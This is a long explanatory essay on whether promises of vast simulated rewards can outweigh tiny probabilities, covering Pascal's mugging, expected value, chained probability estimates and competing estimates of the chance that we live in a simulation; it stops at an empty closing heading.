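# Odd requests from simulators: can a promise of many simulated years outweigh a low prior?

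## What is the offer, and where does the problem come from?

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we and the world we observe run on a computer that someone else built. If it is true, the simulators who run the simulation could reward people inside it for what they do, and might have reasons to reward acts that look pointless to us. In the offer at issue, a person performs one odd act, such as spending a day stacking stones in a field and then taking the stacks down. If simulators exist and want that act done, the person gets a very long but finite stretch of good simulated life; otherwise, the person loses a day.

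Most people would not give up a happy day to stack stones for a promised reward of extra simulated life. Yet a standard way of weighing risks can favour stacking the stones if the promised life is long enough. The reward arrives only if four claims hold: we live in a simulation, its simulators reward odd acts at all, stacking stones is the act they reward, and they keep their promise. Suppose the probabilities are 0.1, one in a thousand, one in a million and 0.1. These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and readers can substitute their own. Multiplied together, they give a one in 100 billion chance of reward, which a long enough promised life might still make up for.

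### Simulations, probabilities and expected value

Much of the present interest in the simulation hypothesis goes back to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom explains that the argument aims to show only that at least one of three claims is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage of technology, civilisations at that stage hardly ever run simulations of their own evolutionary past, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. Someone who is confident of either of the first two can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a figure.

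Bostrom describes the simulators as natural beings, perhaps finite ones, subject to the laws of their own level of reality (base reality, if nobody is simulating that level too). They could still watch what happens here and intervene. An afterlife in another simulation would be a real possibility, and Bostrom allows that simulators might reward people for their behaviour, "perhaps in accordance with familiar moral or religious norms". This accounts for the promised reward but not for the odd request, since no familiar moral code has a place for stacking stones.

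A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. According to the FAQ, if human civilisation came close to technological maturity without meeting any obvious danger, early extinction would look less likely and the simulation hypothesis more likely. Suppose the hypothesis has a prior of 0.1, and that such safe progress has a probability of 0.4 if we live in a simulation and 0.2 if we do not (these numbers are invented). The probability that we live in a simulation and progress safely is 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04. The probability that we do not live in one and progress safely is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. Safe progress therefore has a total probability of 0.22, and the posterior is 0.04 / 0.22, or about 0.18. Evidence of the same strength would raise a prior of one in a million to about two in a million.

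Expected value is used to decide how to act when outcomes are uncertain. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates this with a coin game that costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars on heads and nothing on tails. Heads leaves the player two dollars up and tails one dollar down, so the expected value is (½ × 2) + (½ × −1), or half a dollar, and a player who values money at its face value should play. If the prize were two dollars, the expected value would be zero, and playing and declining would be equally good. The simulators' offer likewise has a break-even promise, which is the length of promised life at which the expected gain equals the loss from doing the act.

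### Two muggers

The problem takes its name from *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an October 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" (the simulated world in the film of that name) to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of that many threes, a number with far more digits than the known universe has atoms, and the stranger's number has four arrows.

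The threat assumes more than the simulation hypothesis. Yudkowsky notes that our world would have to run inside a larger environment, that environment would have to be able to simulate arbitrarily large machines, and the stranger would have to be in contact with an operator outside. Each added assumption makes the story less probable. But Yudkowsky had in mind a formal version of Occam's razor called Solomonoff induction, in which a hypothesis's probability depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Since a very short program can produce a very large number, the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. In his example, a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, is still very nearly 3↑↑↑↑3.

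Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than hand over five dollars on these grounds. He worried about an AI that followed the calculation exactly and had no instinct to dismiss the stranger. He had no solution and asked philosophers for one.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the story into a three-page dialogue and changed the stakes. The victim is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks for Pascal's wallet now and promises to bring him something better tomorrow. Pascal's first answers are sensible. He thinks there is perhaps one chance in a thousand that the mugger would come back with ten times the ten livres in the wallet. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal replies that 20,000 livres is much less likely, since he doubts that the man has so much money.

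The mugger then changes currency. Pascal measures value in happy days of life, counts 2,000 of them as exactly twice as good as 1,000, and recognises no upper limit. The mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to grant any finite number of such days. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers at about one in a quadrillion (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros). For the chance that he has them and will also keep whatever promise he makes, Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would be a fair bet, with an expected gain of zero. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which is about 2.7 quadrillion years. The sum is:

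(10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶) − 1 day = 100 − 1 = 99 days

Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Much depends on the fact that the mugger gets Pascal to agree to a single probability, covering any promise the mugger might make, before naming a number of days. Pascal had refused to use a single probability when the promise was in livres. Whether he should have refused again depends on how fast his belief in a promise should fall as the promise grows.

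The offer to the stone-stacker takes its setting from Yudkowsky and its type of reward from Bostrom. It also fits the usual meaning of "Pascal's mugging". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* stresses that the term requires very small probabilities as well as very high stakes. Someone who thought there was a one in ten chance that everything in the offer was true would be facing a very good ordinary gamble.

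### Finite and infinite rewards

Just before he pays, Bostrom's Pascal finally wonders whether he has become confused about infinity, because he has heard criticisms of "Pascal's Wager". The mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", so Pascal can't use the most familiar objection, that the argument depends on infinite values.

In the historical wager, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, wagering for God brings an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has some finite value. Let p be the probability that God exists. The expected value of wagering for God is then ∞ × p plus a finite amount, which is infinite whether p is one in two or one in a trillion, as long as it is above zero. The philosophers Duff and Hájek pointed out that other choices also have infinite expected value. Tossing a coin and wagering for God only on heads does, because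 half of ∞ is ∞. So does wagering only if a lottery ticket wins, or going out for a hamburger, given some small chance of ending up a believer anyway. Everything ties for first place, so the calculation gives no reason to choose one action over another. Rival gods who each offer an infinite reward tie as well, which is why Yudkowsky thought the original wager easy to deal with.

A finite reward breaks the ties that an infinite reward creates. If Bostrom's Pascal tosses a coin to decide about the wallet, his expected gain drops from 99 days to 49.5. If a second mugger, half as credible, makes the same promise on the next corner, that promise is worth 50 days before costs, compared with 100 for the first. The expected value is now definite, and it depends on the probability as much as on the number of days. Anyone who wants to reject this result has to dispute one of the numbers or the rule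 that combines them.

A finite promise can also be almost as effective as an infinite one. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson observe that the wager's potential audience is finite, so there is a smallest positive probability that any member assigns to God's existence. A large enough finite reward outweighs what a person gives up by wagering, even at that probability. But to say how large the reward must be for the stone-stacker, someone has to put figures on the four claims and defend them.

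*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, complicates this contrast by showing that infinite rewards need not all be equal. Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, which add infinite and infinitesimal values to the ordinary numbers. On his account, the endless sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number ω, the sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω, and a chance p of a reward worth ω has an expected value of pω. A coin toss for heaven is then worth half of heaven, so it no longer ties with the certainty of heaven. But any ordinary positive probability of ω still outweighs every finite quantity, so on Ord's theory p matters when someone compares two infinite rewards but makes no difference when the alternative is keeping one happy day.

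Even if every payoff is finite, the expected utility may have no definite value. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) considers an agent that gives some positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its evidence, where those probabilities never fall below some computable floor. The agent's utility function is computable and has no upper limit. De Blanc constructs a sequence of these hypotheses whose payoffs exceed any computable function infinitely often, and so grow large enough to offset the shrinking probabilities. Infinitely many terms of the sum then have a size of one or more, so the sum never settles on a value. A computable utility function avoids this only if it is bounded. The calculation in Bostrom's alley avoids the problem because it has only one promise and one probability. A person who valued extra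 days without limit and tried to weigh every possible promise from every possible simulator would face the problem de Blanc describes.

### Requests that arrive and requests that people infer

Both muggers tell the victim what they want and what will follow. As far as anyone knows, no simulator has asked anyone to stack stones, though a person might still come up with the idea by wondering what simulators would like.

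The economist Robin Hanson worked through the silent case some years before either mugger appeared. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) argued that a decision should rest on a weighted average over the worlds one might be living in, so any chance of being in a simulation should have some influence on it. He guessed what simulators want by analogy with the simulations people make now and their reasons for making them. Perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations will exist for entertainment, so all else equal it is better to be entertaining. Some simulators may like to play "a moral God", so one might do well to live a life they would praise. Hanson's list of dramatic qualities includes being strange, which is about as close as he comes to recommending odd acts, but he gives no reason to choose one odd act over another.

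A delivered request does pick one out, and it is also evidence that can update a prior. Bostrom's mugger admits that his word is not conclusive but insists that it must count a little in his favour. The same point came up in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. One commenter remarked that typing QWERTYUIOP could, for all anyone knows, cause enormous suffering outside the simulation, but that this is no reason to avoid typing it, because it could as easily save lives. The commenter asked why refusing the stranger five dollars should be any different. The reply was that the stranger had said what would happen, and people keep their word more often than they would by chance.

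Others doubt that the messenger matters much. In the forum discussion *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, a commenter asks whether a few "cheap and familiar statements" really change the probability of the threat, and tells anyone vulnerable to the argument that "you can mug yourself just fine without my help". Hájek and Jackson make the same point by imagining someone in a stadium crowd who has never spoken to Pascal. There is some probability that this person has the mugger's powers and would repay the gift of a wallet many times over. If Pascal follows the calculation, it seems he should offer this stranger his wallet, then find another stranger and do it again. They add that the stranger might equally punish the gift with many days of misery, which makes it hard to see what the result of the calculation would be.

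Whether the stone-stacker has received a message mostly affects the one-in-a-million figure. Without a message, nothing distinguishes stacking stones from countless other odd acts, and one in a million may well be too high. If a message named the act, how far the figure should move would depend on who else might have had a reason to send the message.

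## How do the probabilities combine into one number?

The stone-stacker's four probabilities multiply because each applies only to the cases left by the one before. If 100 billion people were considering the offer, spread over different kinds of world in proportion to each kind's probability, one in ten of them, or 10 billion, would live in simulations. One in a thousand of those, or 10 million, would have simulators who reward some odd act. For ten of these people the act would be stacking stones, and one of the ten would have simulators who deliver the reward. Someone who can't tell which of the 100 billion people they are therefore has a one in 100 billion chance of the reward, or 10⁻¹¹.

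Three of these proportions need names. The request factor is the probability that simulators reward some odd act, given that we are simulated. The specificity factor is the probability that stacking stones is the rewarded act, given that some odd act is. Follow-through is the probability that the simulators deliver the reward once someone has done the act. The calculation is then:

P(reward) = P(simulated) × request factor × specificity factor × follow-through

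10⁻¹¹ = 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.000001 × 0.1

The request factor is the probability that simulators reward odd acts, given that simulators exist. The overall probability that simulators exist and reward odd acts is one in 10,000. Using that figure as the request factor would count the doubt about simulation twice and make the product ten times too low.

Supposing that one condition holds can also change what the simulators are probably like. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one simulator in a hundred takes a close interest in individual lives, that only these simulators reward odd acts, and that they keep half their promises while the others keep none. Across all simulators, the chance that a promise is kept is one in 200. But a person who has reached the last step is dealing with the interested kind, so the right figure is one in two. Bostrom's Pascal reasons similarly. Once he supposes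 that the mugger's powers are real, he lowers the probability by only another factor of ten to allow for the mugger breaking his promise.

### The break-even promise

Let p be the product of the four probabilities, c the number of happy days the act gives up, and N the number of days promised. The expected gain is pN − c, which is zero when N = c / p. For the stone-stacker, c is one day and p is 10⁻¹¹, so the break-even promise is 10¹¹ days, or about 270 million years. This assumes that each promised day is worth as much as the day given up, however many are promised. For Bostrom's Pascal, whose probability was 100,000 times smaller, the break-even promise was 100,000 times as many days.

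A tenfold mistake in any one factor changes the break-even promise tenfold. Someone who became certain that we live in a simulation would still need a promise of 27 million years to break even. The specificity factor accounts for six of the eleven powers of ten, so arguments about which act simulators would reward could change the break-even promise much more than arguments about whether simulators exist.

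### A worked chain for Christian belief

The fullest worked example of such a chain concerns a much more popular act than stacking stones. Goetz (2011), in *Pascal's wager re-examined*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, set out what its author (not a Christian) thought was the best argument for Christianity. It needs five things to be true. We live in a simulation (0.99), it exists for entertainment (0.5), and whoever runs it wants glory inside it and so has some representative here (0.5). This simulator uses Christianity for the purpose (0.25), and will follow through on heaven and hell (0.1). The product is:

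0.99 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0061875

That is about one in 162. The steps about entertainment and glory together correspond to the request factor, and the 0.25 for Christianity is the specificity factor. If Christian belief took away one happy day, the break-even promise would be 162 days. If a lifetime of it took away 1,000 happy days, the promise would have to be about 440 years, still far less than 270 million years. Goetz assumes an afterlife long enough to hold at least 99% of a person's total utility, and concludes that the wager looks worth accepting. Islam does about as well on the same reasoning.

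Commenters disputed every factor. Goetz had written that anyone who accepts the simulation argument should put the chance of being simulated above 0.99, but one commenter noted that the argument leaves three possibilities open and that 1% is very little for the other two. If that chance is 0.1 instead, the product falls to 0.000625.

To assess simulation for entertainment, Goetz compared the 4.5 million processor cores in the hundred largest supercomputers with perhaps a billion home computers and games consoles, and about as many computers at work. A commenter replied that people don't play games on the most powerful machines, and that simulating a world would presumably take a powerful machine. This objection to the method seems right to me, because counting all computers doesn't measure how people use the ones powerful enough to simulate a world.

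Goetz first set the figure for glory above 0.99, because nearly every game gives the player a character. He cut it to 0.5 after a commenter pointed out that the best-selling PC games ever were *The Sims*, its sequel and the multiplayer *World of Warcraft*. Another commenter thought the new figure still measured the wrong thing, since plenty of games include the player without having anyone in the game glorify them. The revision also bears on a commenter's complaint that the numbers looked "just slightly too convenient". With the original 0.99, the product was 0.012, a little over the 1% that this commenter thought the argument needed, and the commenter suspected that Goetz had chosen the inputs, perhaps unconsciously, to reach that threshold.

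The most damaging objection applied Goetz's own method to the 0.25. Goetz had reached that number by treating Christianity, Islam and Judaism as equally likely and leaving a quarter for everything else. A commenter argued that if games are the evidence for what simulators want, the number should be much lower, because far fewer games cast the player as a religious leader than as a conqueror, detective or crook. By that standard Napoleon is a better candidate than Jesus, and the commenter proposed 0.001. This change cuts the product 250-fold, to about 0.000025, and lengthens the break-even promise for giving up one day from 162 days to about 110 years. Goetz called it a good counter-argument, but answered that nobody sees immortal war leaders, so a simulator who wanted one lasting identity throughout the game would have fewer roles to choose from. The commenter replied that this was a new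 condition and needed its own probability in the chain.

Goetz set the probability of follow-through at 0.1 "somewhat arbitrarily". Several commenters thought this far too high, because players lose interest in a game's characters when they stop playing and do not leave the computer running for the characters' benefit. Someone replied that heaven and hell could operate during the game. Another commenter wondered why a simulator kind enough to give characters an afterlife would give it only to those on the right side. This is a problem for any chain of this type, because kindness makes a reward more likely, but a simulator who rewards everyone gives nobody a reason to do the act.

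The factors also depend on each other, as Goetz acknowledged. Players of self-glorifying games are likely to be adolescent boys, and so are people who burn insects with magnifying glasses. The multiplication is still valid, but the 0.1 has to describe simulators who want glory, and they may be worse than average at keeping promises.

One commenter used a similar list and got a probability of less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, more than 10 quadrillion times below Goetz's result. Part of the gap comes from a misunderstanding, because the commenter gave one in 100 million to a simulation made for religious purposes, whereas Goetz meant a game that happens to contain a religion. Even so, the two followed almost the same steps, and the break-even promise was 162 days for Goetz and over 5 quadrillion years for the commenter.

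### Too few steps and too many

A chain that leaves out a necessary step makes the reward look too probable. Besides the lasting identity, commenters found at least two missing steps in Goetz's argument. One was that Earth has to matter to the simulator. In a game about galactic empires, humanity might be a minor species that no player ever discovers among the roughly 10²¹ stars in the observable universe. The other was that the worship may have to be sincere. A god who wants heartfelt worship may not reward people who worship because of a calculation, and might even punish them for spoiling the game. The stone-stacker has the same problem. If only half of the simulators who reward stone-stacking would still do so for someone motivated by the reward, and the follow-through figure does not already allow for this, the break-even promise doubles to about 550 million years.

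The opposite mistake is to multiply so many cautious guesses that almost anything looks impossible. Yudkowsky's example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*).

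An event with a 2% chance does sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky allowed that a low starting estimate might have been reasonable. He objected to the 25% because a Trump who passes four stages is probably a strong candidate, and it is hard to revise one's beliefs as far for an imagined surprise as for a real one. Yudkowsky, who advised against the method altogether, added that people often overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome and tend to avoid probabilities near zero or one. If six stages each have a 90% chance, the combined chance is 53%, but a forecaster who feels safer putting each stage at 50% will get 2%.

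That advice goes too far. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so any error must be in the steps or the figures. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of Yudkowsky's argument, describes the fallacy only as "purported". The most detailed defence came from Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Yudkowsky's original post called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that every figure had been conditional on the earlier steps going well, as a footnote explained, and that there was only one serious route to revival. Kaufman conceded that the first version had too many categories of "other" failure, which together came to 75%. In Kaufman's experience, businesses predict how many visitors will become customers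 much better by estimating each step than by guessing the total.

Calling the figures conditional is not enough, however. The AI researcher Max Harms gives the example of someone who estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI one year at a time for a century. If 99% "feels reasonable" for any given year, the person gets a 63% chance of extinction without having learned anything about the danger. Someone could estimate the chance of receiving a long reward in the same way. If simulators had a 99% chance of keeping their promise each year, they would keep a promise of 1,000 years to the end only about once in 23,000 times.

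Some claims do need many separate things to happen. In an exchange published as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the researcher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of predicting that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He advises dividing an argument where it naturally divides and, if one underlying cause would make several steps true together, making that cause a step.

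The stone-stacker's chain is more like the shark example than the nomination example. It has only four steps, the reward as described needs all of them, and a single factor accounts for most of the low probability. There is more reason to doubt the request factor. A sceptic could reach one in a thousand by listing ten requirements (that simulators notice individuals, understand them, care what they do, and so on) and giving each a 50% chance. If simulators who met the first few requirements would nearly always meet the rest, the true figure could be a hundred times higher.

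### Uncertain figures and uncertain arguments

Each factor is a single number that stands in for a range of possibilities. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show how much uncertainty this can hide in estimates of the chance of alien life. Their toy example multiplies nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, to get the probability that intelligent life arises at a star. Using the average of 0.1 for each factor gives a probability of one in a billion, or an expected 100 inhabited systems in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If that probability were exactly right, the chance of an empty galaxy would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

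Expected value is less sensitive to uncertainty about the probabilities, because it depends only on the average probability. If the uncertainties are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, however wide the spread. But the inputs have to be averages, and a person's best guess is often something else, such as a median. When Sandberg and colleagues recombined published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, the median was 100 and the mean was 53 million.

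Suppose the stone-stacker assigns a 90% chance to the specificity factor being one in a billion and a 10% chance to its being one in 100,000. The average is one in a million, as in the running example, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely figure. Using only the one-in-a-billion figure would make the break-even promise a thousand times longer, or about 270 billion years.

The whole calculation might also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only the probability if its argument is sound. Writing X for the event and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is:

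P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the overall probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model on which between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do, so one in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess about flaws.

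For the stone-stacker, a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, with a one in a million chance of reward if it is, would contribute 10⁻⁹. That is a hundred times the calculated product and would lower the break-even promise to about 2.7 million years. But the one in a million figure is unsupported. A flaw in the argument would be a reason to distrust 10⁻¹¹, but not to expect a reward for stacking stones any more than for leaving them alone. The correction is more useful for collider accidents, the test case that Ord and colleagues discuss, because physicists can at least describe what might go wrong if a safety argument failed.

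### Other routes to the same reward

Goetz wrote that the probability of Christianity's being mostly correct is greater than the product. The product covers only one route to the reward, and any other route adds to the total. For example, Christianity could be true in base reality, or in a simulation that someone built for research. The product is therefore a lower bound, provided its factors are not too high, but the commenters thought several of them were too high.

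Missing a route makes the estimate too low, just as adding an unnecessary step does. Arbital notes that Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, was unnecessary because Trump had collected enough delegates in the fifth. The stone-stacker might likewise get the promised life from simulators who reward any harmless eccentricity, or from some powerful being in base reality. If one such route had a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and never coincided with the original, the total would be 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and the break-even promise would fall to about 137 million years. If the routes could coincide, the probability of the overlap would have to be subtracted. Only routes that depend on the act count, so simulators who give everyone an afterlife add nothing, and any who reward people for refusing would reduce the total.

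Adding the probabilities of separate routes can go wrong in the same way as multiplying the probabilities of steps. The pseudonymous writer TFD warns in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* that a long list of slightly overestimated possibilities will make almost any event look likely. Someone might think of 1,000 ways in which stacking stones could earn a long simulated life and give each a one in a billion chance, because smaller numbers feel overconfident. These would add up to one in a million, which is 100,000 times the probability of the original chain, and the break-even promise would fall from 270 million years to about 2,700.

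## How likely is it that we are in a simulation?

Philosophers have written more about the first probability in the stone-stacker's chain, the chance that we live in a simulation, than about the other three. It is 0.1 in the running example. People who have thought hard about it give estimates from close to zero to above 0.99, and some deny that there is a right answer.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's 2003 argument rests on counting people. Suppose a fraction f of civilisations like ours survive to the posthuman stage, a fraction g of the survivors run simulations of their ancestors, and each civilisation that does so runs n of them on average. If a simulation contains about as many people as the history it imitates, then for every person in base reality with experiences like ours there are f × g × n simulated ones. So:

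simulated share = fgn / (fgn + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred survives (f), one survivor in a hundred runs ancestor simulations (g) and each of those runs a million (n), then fgn is 100 and about 99% of people like us are simulated. Bostrom thinks n could be far larger, because a computer the size of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. If n is that large, at least one of Bostrom's three options must be true: f is tiny, g is tiny, or the simulated share is close to one.

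Two more steps lead from there to "we probably live in a simulation". The first is to reject the options on which simulations hardly ever happen. The second is to accept what Bostrom calls a "bland indifference principle". On this principle, if 99% of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and nothing else we know bears on which kind we are, each of us should be 99% confident of being simulated. In *Simulation Expectation* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas compares this to a smoker whose only relevant information is that one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer, and who should therefore put their own risk at one in fifteen.

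Bostrom accepts the indifference principle but does not reject the first two options. As Thomas reads the 2003 paper, this leaves Bostrom with a probability of about a third that we are in a simulation. Popular versions of the argument often leave out the first two options. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, gives only the third when it reports Bostrom as concluding that simulated minds would vastly outnumber biological ones, so that any given conscious being is far more likely to be simulated.

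### Two rules for finding oneself

The indifference principle is a rule for dividing confidence among the observers in one world. It leaves open whether the number of observers should also affect which world people think they are in, and the two main rules for such self-locating beliefs differ on this. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were randomly chosen from the observers in their world, and a world is not more probable because it has more observers. Under the self-indication assumption, they also multiply each world's probability by the number of observers in it who are like them.

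Suppose there are two possible worlds with equal prior probability. The first contains a single civilisation in base reality, and the second contains the same civilisation plus 99 simulations of it, each with the same population. Under self-sampling, the probability of being simulated is 0.5 × 0.99, or 0.495. Under self-indication, the second world gets 100 times the weight of the first because it has 100 times as many people, so the probability of being simulated is 99/101, or about 98%.

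Sleeping Beauty is the standard test case for the two rules. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Each time she wakes, they ask her how likely it is that the coin landed heads. She answers one half if she follows self-sampling and one third if she follows self-indication.

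*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (October 2026) defends one third by imagining an outsider, Prince Probability, who knows the set-up. He knows that Beauty will wake at least once, and he gives heads a probability of one half. He lowers it to one third only when he enters a lab and finds her awake, because tails makes this twice as likely. If Beauty has the same information as the Prince, she should agree with him. A defender of one half can answer that the Prince might have found her asleep, whereas Beauty could never have observed herself asleep.

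Self-indication also gives a theory a trillionfold advantage for implying that there are a trillion times more people like us, before anyone has looked for evidence. Anyone who distrusts Pascal's mugger for promising huge numbers has some reason to distrust self-indication too.

### Kipping's half and Thomas's high odds

The astronomer David Kipping applies what amounts to self-sampling in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020). Kipping merges Bostrom's first two options into a "physical hypothesis", on which nobody ever simulates conscious beings, and gives it the same prior as the hypothesis that somebody does. If there are N simulated realities under the second hypothesis, and one base reality, then:

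P(simulated) = ½ × N / (N + 1)

The probability that we are in a simulation is 25% with one simulation and 49.5% with 99, and it never reaches 50%. Elon Musk has said there is a one in billions chance that this is base reality. Kipping argues that this figure comes from counting realities as though the physical hypothesis were already false.

The ceiling of one half comes entirely from the even priors. Someone who gave Bostrom's three options a third each would get a ceiling of one third, and someone 80% sure that civilisations run such simulations would get a ceiling of 80%. Kipping acknowledges that even odds may be too high for the simulation hypothesis, which is the more complicated one. Whatever the priors, under self-sampling the probability that we are simulated cannot exceed the probability that simulations of people like us exist.

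Thomas avoids that limit with a different argument. The classic argument needs evidence that simulated people outnumber the rest, but our observations are evidence about base reality only if we live there. If we live in a simulation, we know very little about how many people live in the world running it or what they do with their computers. Thomas therefore starts by supposing that we are not simulated. Ordinary evidence about computing and human motives is then evidence about base reality, and we can use it to estimate the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people on worlds much like 21st-century Earth. Thomas then proves that, if nothing else we know is relevant, the odds that we are simulated are at least as high as this expected ratio.

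In Thomas's example, if we are not simulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us and a 10% chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people 100 to 1. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 100), or 10. Compared with being unsimulated in a world with simulations, being unsimulated in a world without them is nine times as likely, and being simulated is 100 times as likely. The weights are 9, 1 and 100, so the odds of being simulated are 100 to 10, a probability of about 91%. A small chance of very many simulations is enough to make it likely that we are in one, even though they probably don't exist if we live in base reality.

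The result depends heavily on whether the 10% is assigned before or after supposing that we are not simulated. Suppose someone who follows self-sampling gives simulations a 10% chance before considering who they are. In a world with simulations, only one person in 101 is unsimulated, so the supposition "I am not simulated" is strong evidence against simulations. It cuts the 10% to about 0.1% and the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people to 0.11, so the probability of being simulated is just under 10%. Thomas's theorem still holds here, but the high figure requires keeping the 10% after supposing that we live in base reality, as self-indication recommends. The researcher Joe Carlsmith has accused Thomas of using the lesson of the classic argument at one step and dropping it at the next.

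Thomas is more worried about what we should count as "people like us". Our universe seems to be vast and mostly lifeless, and simulators could save effort by faking the empty parts. If people like us must really live in such a universe, few simulated people qualify and the expected ratio drops. If they don't have to, the definition leaves out evidence that we are not simulated. Thomas tentatively suggests that we know only that the universe looks vast and mostly lifeless, which would be equally true in a good simulation.

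The choice of rule can even determine whether new evidence raises or lowers the probability that we are simulated. Kipping concludes that if humanity started to run simulations with conscious inhabitants, we would very probably be simulated ourselves, because the physical hypothesis would be false. Thomas denies that this follows in general, since most simulated worlds may run no simulations of their own. Suppose base reality runs 100 simulations, each of which runs 100 more, and those run none. Then 99% of worlds run no simulations. Now suppose we start with Kipping's even priors and this hierarchy, then discover that our own world runs 100 simulations. Under self-sampling, the discovery raises the probability that we are simulated from just under 50% to about 99%. Under self-indication, it lowers the probability from about 99.98% to about 99%.

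### Chalmers's quarter and its critic

In the book *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers puts the probability that we are in a simulation at about 25%. Chalmers argues that we probably are in one unless something prevents the creation of large numbers of simulated people like us. Such people might not be conscious or might take too much computing power, or civilisations might die out or choose not to make them. The 25% estimate implies roughly a 75% chance that some obstacle of this sort exists.

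Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, thinks this is still far too high. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), he questions why anyone would run such a simulation. Researchers could learn what they wanted from a small, brief simulation instead of a whole world. As recreation, simulating a world with this much suffering would be rather sadistic. Farming people for electricity, as the machines do in *The Matrix*, makes no sense because the people have to be fed. Defenders can answer that nobody knows what simulators would want, and multiply the probability by some factor to account for that uncertainty. But the simulation argument was supposed to show that our own picture of the world predicts huge numbers of deceived minds, and Godfrey-Smith thinks it loses much of its force each time a step relies on our not knowing something.

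Godfrey-Smith's other main objection is about consciousness. Simulating minds takes few resources only if they are pure software, and he doubts that software can have experiences like ours. He draws on Bruno van Swinderen's research on flies to suggest that experience depends on large-scale electrical oscillations in the brain as well as signals between individual neurons, and that exact timing matters to both. A computer can store numbers that represent an oscillation without containing anything that oscillates in the right way. He presents this as a bet about how brains work and accepts that he might be wrong.

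The objection's effect again depends on the rule. Someone who gave the objection a 90% chance of being right would cut Kipping's ceiling from 50% to 5%. Under self-indication, the 10% chance that it is wrong could still outweigh the other 90% if there would be enough simulated people in that case.

Godfrey-Smith also points out that anyone who suspects they are in a simulation should suspect their own memories, including everything they remember about computers and why people build simulations. He thinks a person who takes the doubt that far has too little left to reason with, though he does not conclude that the hypothesis refutes itself. This is a problem for the stone-stacker, who still has to estimate three more probabilities.

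### Is there a right figure at all?

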